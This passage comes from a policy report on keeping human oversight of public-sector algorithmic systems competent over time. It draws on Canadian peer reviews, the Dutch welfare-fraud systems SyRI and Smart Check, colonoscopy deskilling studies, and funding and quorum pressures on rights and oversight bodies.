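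The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. It can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. Publishing that reason is encouraged but optional, so the public may see a criticism without learning why the department did not act on it.

The guide calls for both technical and ethical expertise. Its examples of ethical fields include privacy, public policy and diversity, but neither the technical nor the ethical examples include the law that the system applies. It also recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

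Reviewers can also come from within government. The immigration department, IRCC, had data scientists at the foreign ministry review one of its programs. The program sorts work permit applications under International Experience Canada, a scheme for young people, and automatically approves the eligibility part of routine ones. An officer then checks whether there is a reason to refuse the person entry and makes the final decision.

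IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* raised no significant concerns about the program. But the reviewers warned that officers might carry out the remaining checks less strictly if they knew that the program had approved someone's eligibility. They asked the department to explain how it would train officers to avoid this.

In response, the department described its existing training. All processing staff had access to a recorded online session before the program's launch in November 2023. They also had a user manual, which omitted the sorting rules to reduce automation bias. Officers who do not know the rules cannot substitute them for their own judgement, but they also cannot tell when the program has misapplied one, which was a problem for the advisers in Polish job centres.

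The review had a clearer effect on quality checks. The department revised its plan to specify who would monitor the program and report on it. Twice a week, staff were to reassess a random sample of applications in full. These checks could reveal errors that no officer had noticed and gaps in the training. The department does not say in the published summary whether officers became less strict.

Other federal bodies reviewed at least two more of the department's programs. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) records that the National Research Council examined one for visitor visas in 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor records lists Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, as the reviewer. Reviewers from another department can find technical faults, but they may hesitate to say that the government should not automate a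 decision at all. They are also less likely than a migrants' group to know what happens to people after a wrongful refusal.

A university or campaign group would have more freedom, but the department would still choose its reviewer and might pay the fee. The guide treats payment, earlier work on the system and personal ties as possible conflicts of interest. Refusing to pay would limit reviews to people who can afford to work for nothing. It would be better for a central body to choose the reviewer and for the department to pay the fee.

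Police forces that refuse outside review on grounds of secrecy may reasonably fear that suspects could evade a system if they knew exactly how it worked. Canada's rules also suggest a way for experts to examine a sensitive system without exposing it. Reviewers must have the appropriate security clearance, and a department can publish a summary when security prevents it from releasing the full report.

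An expert who has promised secrecy to get clearance cannot ask people in a heavily policed neighbourhood about details of the system. Police could reduce this problem by publishing the system's purpose, the types of data it uses and its error rates for different groups. Community organisations could then comment on those facts while the cleared expert examined the rest.

### Experts for workers and a voice for claimants

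The Platform Work Directive allows workers' representatives to choose an expert to help them when a delivery or ride-hailing company consults them about its algorithms. If the company has more than 250 workers in the country, it has to pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate.

The company does not have to accept the expert's opinion. But it must involve workers' representatives in its own evaluation of the system, and if that evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. An expert who helps the representatives demonstrate such a risk could therefore have considerable influence. Because the directive is so new, no one can yet say how often this happens.

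People who apply to the benefits agency have no comparable right. The agency must assess how the program affects their fundamental rights, but the AI Act does not require it to consult them. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests involving stakeholders. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

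Claimants could contribute facts that neither the program nor the caseworker has. For example, if seasonal workers often receive their wages a month late, the program might treat the payments as undeclared income and raise the workers' fraud scores. The workers would recognise the problem immediately, while a data scientist might see only a group with unusual earnings. The agency could then correct the program and add the example to caseworker training.

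Russo Botero and Scott argue that an assessment should involve affected groups and experts in both fundamental rights and the field concerned. The agency should respond to their concerns, explain its decisions and remain willing to abandon the system. They warn that the assessment could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise, and they call for extra funding so that people can take part. Because a few claimants cannot represent everybody, an agency should recruit them through several organisations and check their accounts against its files.

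The Commission may yet strengthen participation through the template for these assessments, on which it has been collecting comments. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called for public consultation on the template and said its members were well placed to advise on the assessments. The Commission could easily add a question about whom the agency consulted and what it changed as a result. This would not force the agency to consult anyone, but if the agency left the answer blank, the regulator would have a reason to ask why.

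### Training from outside bodies

Outside bodies also train staff directly. On 4 February 2026, FRA taught part of an online seminar on biometric data for officers of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The officers work with automatic gates and self-service machines that check travellers' faces or fingerprints. FRA's *Fundamental rights training when using biometrics* describes lessons on data quality, data protection, children's rights and access to remedies. These lessons are closer to the law of the officers' own field than a general AI course would be.

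In March 2026 FRA held another webinar, for 380 participants from law enforcement. The attendance figure does not measure what they learned or whether they now treat people differently, and no published evidence shows that either webinar changed practice.

FRA could measure at least the first step without much expense. It could randomly divide 380 people into two groups of 190, train one group, test both, and then train the other. The test might ask whether a facial recognition match proves someone's identity. About a third of surveyed British officers were wrong or unsure about this. If training reduced that share to a fifth, FRA would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

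A good test result would not show that officers corroborated matches before acting on them. Police forces would have to let someone check this in a sample of case files from before and after the training. Outside trainers rarely have access to such files, so they would need to arrange access with the force before the course began.

### Two Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud

Dutch campaigners stopped SyRI, a national system that combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil-liberties groups sued the state, and the trade union FNV joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people could not see or check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

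Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw found that the city had sought academic advice, tested the model for bias and consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council objected to the system, but the city went ahead with a trial in 2023.

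The city's staff learned from the trial that a correction can work on old data and fail on new applications. An early version of the model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In the trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

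The Participation Council was not solely responsible for ending Smart Check, since the city stopped it only after the disappointing trial. But the Council's objection raised the question of whether a city should score people for suspicion when they ask for help, and better data could not settle that. Academics and consultants could advise on how to make the model fairer, and people on benefits could explain what being scored by it would be like.

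Outside advice is weak if an agency can ignore it, but a veto would give power to people nobody elected, and one group might block a system that would help another. Courts have the power and legitimacy to stop an unlawful system, but they are slow. The SyRI judgment came more than five years after the system's legal basis took effect, and most benefit claimants could not have brought such a case themselves. The law could instead require an agency to publish its answer to each serious objection before launching a system, and allow a regulator to delay the launch if the answers were inadequate.

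## Evidence on the continuity of oversight

A regulator that delays a launch can protect people only at the start of a system's life. A benefits agency may use a scoring program for ten years, and caseworkers who oversee it well in the first month may not do so in the last. Whether oversight stays competent depends on updates to the system, changes of staff, how well each person maintains their attention and skill, and whether the institutions involved survive. The best measurements concern skill and come from hospitals.

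### Updates after approval

Public bodies tend to check a system when a project reaches a new stage. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal one. Those who ran projects said they consulted data protection, cybersecurity or accessibility staff when they started a project, processed a new kind of data, moved to a new stage of deployment or added a feature. They did not generally see governance as continuing after approval.

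The staff who approved projects could also veto them, and relations with these staff were often adversarial. Some interviewees reported scaling a project down before showing it to them. A team that expects such disputes has a reason to describe an update as routine maintenance.

Six interviews cannot show how common these habits are. Schmitz and colleagues found their interviewees through a course on AI, so the officials may have been more interested in the subject than their coworkers. The paper is mainly about AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, and its argument that agents will need continuous supervision is partly a forecast. But the officials described procedures that their agencies already used for other digital projects.

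A check triggered by an event depends on someone recognising the event. Suppose the software company retrains the scoring program on newer data without changing what caseworkers see on the screen. The caseworkers have learned that a high score usually means an undeclared job. After the update, most high scores come from irregular earnings that the law permits, so their experience now misleads them. The EDPS checklist recommends reviewing oversight after every update to guard against this danger, but it does not measure how often the problem arises.

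Training can also become obsolete when the law changes before the software is updated. If parliament raises the limit on part-time earnings, the program may keep flagging people whose earnings are now within the limit. An agency therefore needs to retrain staff after changes in benefits law as well as after software updates.

Caseworkers may well miss such changes, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did. A caseworker who handles 20 flags a week would see one wrong flag a week if 5% were wrong, and two if the rate doubled. An analyst would need to check about 430 flagged files from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of confirming that increase.

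It would be quicker to run the same past files through both versions of the program. The agency would see at once which scores had changed, and a benefits specialist could work out why. The agency could then use the files with the largest changes in a short retraining session. The software company would have to keep the old version available, which the agency could require in its contract.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes reviews at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months, which must cover incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how much the system does on its own. These reviews would take place even if no one had noticed an update. However, a faulty update could affect claimants for months before the next review, so an agency would still need to check updates when it learns of them.

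Schmitz and colleagues argue that separate compliance teams cannot supervise AI agents continuously, and that much of the responsibility must move to the departments that use them, with some central oversight remaining. Their interviewees said that staff in those departments had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw extra duties as a burden. Some interviewees had better experiences with steering teams that brought project and compliance staff together.

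### Staff turnover and rotation

When a trained caseworker leaves, the agency loses both her training and what she learned from years of handling files. The evidence on how this affects oversight is mostly indirect. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, analysed how doctors in England and Wales oversee one another's decisions. A senior doctor asks a junior one to explain a recommendation, and the junior doctor learns what to look for by answering. Because a team shares this oversight, it can survive one departure better than an arrangement that relies on a single expert.

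Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 health service report which found that hospitals had trouble retaining digital professionals, partly because their pay scale classed them as administrative or clerical staff. Few held senior posts. Regulators that compete with software companies for data scientists could easily have the same problem. But the article is mainly conceptual and does not measure what happens to oversight after such staff leave.

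It also describes a slower loss. Doctors learn to oversee others partly by doing routine work themselves, and automation may take that work away. Similarly, if the benefits program settled all the simple claims, new caseworkers would start with the difficult ones and might never learn to decide a claim without a score. Once enough experienced caseworkers had retired, nobody in the office would know how. The office could reserve some simple claims for trainees to decide by hand, though this would be somewhat slower.

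Continuity of oversight may depend heavily on one post, as a case from the United States shows. In spring 2026 a privacy officer in the civil rights division of the Justice Department resigned. According to KIOS's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026), the department had obtained voter rolls from 17 states and planned to run them through a Homeland Security data system to find noncitizens and people who had died. It had not published the privacy notices and assessments that federal law requires, which departments typically prepare with their privacy officer. These documents were already missing before he resigned, but his departure meant that a successor would have to learn the project's history just as the department was preparing to share the data.

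Staff turnover is one reason a unit should not leave an unusual case to one person. If a quarter of the staff left each year, a person who handled the case would have a 58% chance of leaving within three years. If two people handled it, the chance of both leaving in that time would be 33%, assuming they leave independently. That is still a high risk, so the unit also needs a written record of the signs that revealed the fault, the documents that proved it and the rule it broke.

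The EDPS recommends rotating operators to avoid habituation, since someone who has seen the same kind of flag for years may stop checking it properly. This advice seems to conflict with keeping experienced people in post, and experience can also protect against error, as it partly did in the mammogram experiment.

The conflict is limited because the checklist refers to rotating operators "across tasks", which does not require moving them to another field. A caseworker could switch from reviewing fraud flags to examining appeals and still use the same benefits law. Institutions would lose more experience under Laux's proposal to limit how long anyone holds a supervisory role, because it would remove people from oversight altogether.

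A specialised unit of six could divide its work into reviewing samples of decisions, examining complaints and testing updates, with two people on each task. Each person would change tasks every four months. If the two people on each task rotated two months apart, a newcomer would always join someone who already knew the work. Everyone would do all three tasks each year without having to leave benefits law.

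The unit could use planted errors to test whether four months is the right length for a stint. If staff caught fewer errors towards the end of a stint than in the middle, habituation would be a likely cause and shorter stints might help. If they caught the most at the end, the unit would be moving them too soon. An office with only two overseers could not run such a rota, but it could exchange samples of files with another office if data protection rules allowed it.

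### Loss of attention and skill

A caseworker who stays in the same post can become worse at overseeing a system in two ways. She may stop looking for errors she could still spot, or she may lose the ability to spot them. Fading attention is hard to study in experiments as short as Vicente and Matute's.

The evidence on loss of skill is better. Medical researchers call this deskilling, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as the decline of existing clinical abilities because automation reduces independent practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland.

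These centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors carried out without it, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This was a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

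A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because the season had changed and the patients may have differed. Patients' characteristics make a large difference. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times higher in patients aged 60 or over than in younger ones, according to a summary of the results by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for such factors, and *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* points out that the known differences between the two periods would usually have raised the detection rate. But the researchers could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Results from similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to separate its effect from other changes in those months.

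A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

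| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate with AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When researchers measured the later rate | While doctors used AI for other patients | After the clinics removed the AI | After the clinics removed the AI |

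The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because of when they measured skill. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill might therefore decline during regular use and recover afterwards. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to the benefits office, where caseworkers would use the program every day and need independent judgement while using it.

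The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, three carried out 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The whole group was also still learning during the roughly 17 months between the average dates of the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

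A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after the introduction of AI and found no decline in their unaided detection rates. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, but those with low rates did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that over such a long period, the doctors might have improved without AI.

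These studies tested visual search, a skill that people use hundreds of times a year. A caseworker, however, may need her knowledge of indirect discrimination only a few times a year, so it could fade even in an office without AI. It would be a mistake to assume either that her knowledge would fall by a fifth within three months or that one course at the start of the job would be enough.

The Decoder reports that, after the Polish study, experts called for training, regular practice without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. The planted anomalies and tests without the system in the EDPS checklist serve the same purpose, but the checklist's only item on refresher training is for top management.

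An agency could use test results to decide when staff need a refresher course, but it should not rely too heavily on one person's score, which can fall by chance. Suppose a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors in spring and nine of 20 in autumn. Even if her true detection rate is still 60%, she has about a one in eight chance of scoring nine or lower. If the combined detection rate of 30 caseworkers fell from 60% to 45% on equally difficult files, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The agency could then build the course around the errors they had missed.

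The test also needs to match the problem. A test announced in advance measures skill, since most people concentrate during a test. Planting errors in ordinary work also tests attention, but the agency must be able to remove them before they affect a real applicant. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested a refresher course, so neither shows how often staff would need one.

### Pressure on national rights bodies

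An agency with competent caseworkers can still lose the outside body that would catch their mistakes. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission published its annual report on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which this year covers national human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsmen. According to The Brussels Times (2026), around a fifth of these bodies reported challenges, including intimidation or online attacks against their leaders and legal changes affecting their independence.

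The figure combines several problems, so the share of bodies whose independence was under threat may be well below a fifth. It is also self-reported and covers all of the bodies' work, not just their supervision of AI. It still matters for AI because many of these institutions are Article 77 bodies. A body whose leaders are dealing with threats, or with a law that weakens it, will have less time to study a fraud-scoring program.

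Money is a more common concern. FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), a submission to the Commission for the report, describes a persistent pattern in which governments give these bodies new tasks without the resources to carry them out. It names AI regulation as an area where their role is growing. A lack of expertise and resources also limits how well they can use the Charter.

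Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of Unia, the country's equality body, by 25%. A cut of that size can damage specialised work disproportionately, because a body with only one data scientist loses all of that expertise if she leaves. It may then be unable to interpret the documents it has a right to request.

FRA reports that more national human rights institutions now fully meet the Paris Principles, the international standards for their independence, although Hungary's has lost its top rating. Italy and Spain have set up new equality bodies, and EU directives now set minimum standards for such bodies. The overall trend is therefore not one of decline, but an institution may gain legal powers and lose the staff needed to use them in the same year.

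### Two American boards that lost their quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how US counter-terrorism programmes affect people's rights. In January 2025, President Trump fired two of its members without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). This left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum.

The board's staff kept working, and in spring 2026 they published a detailed report on Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect communications of foreigners abroad. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the report found that FBI searches of this data for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% complied with the latest rules. The staff were also concerned that agents might have become reluctant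 to make proper searches, much as someone overseeing an algorithmic system can become too suspicious of sound outputs.

The report is evidence that an institution's expertise can outlast its leaders. But a staff report does not carry the authority of a decision by the board's members, and it cannot show which other investigations a full board would have opened. The dismissed members are still asking the courts to rule that the president had no power to remove them. In November 2026 their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had changed the board's founding law to make it independent, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

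The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, does not specialise in algorithms, but the effects of the interruption to its work are easier to trace. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president fired one of its members, and regained it on 7 January 2026. Regional offices meanwhile investigated some complaints and held union elections, but the board could not issue final decisions, according to The National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), and a backlog was waiting for the new members.

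In its first published decision after the gap, the labour board said that regional directors could keep using the powers it had delegated to them even if it lost its quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). It could easily lose its quorum, since only three of its five seats were filled in April and it needs three members to operate. In December 2025, the same appeals court that is hearing the privacy board case ruled that Congress could not prevent the president from removing members of the labour board without cause.

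European regulators work under different constitutions, but they could prepare for vacancies in a similar way. A market surveillance authority could decide in advance which inspections, document requests and urgent orders its staff may continue if it has no chair or too few board members. An inspection of a benefits agency, for example, could then continue for a while, provided the authority could still pay its inspectors.
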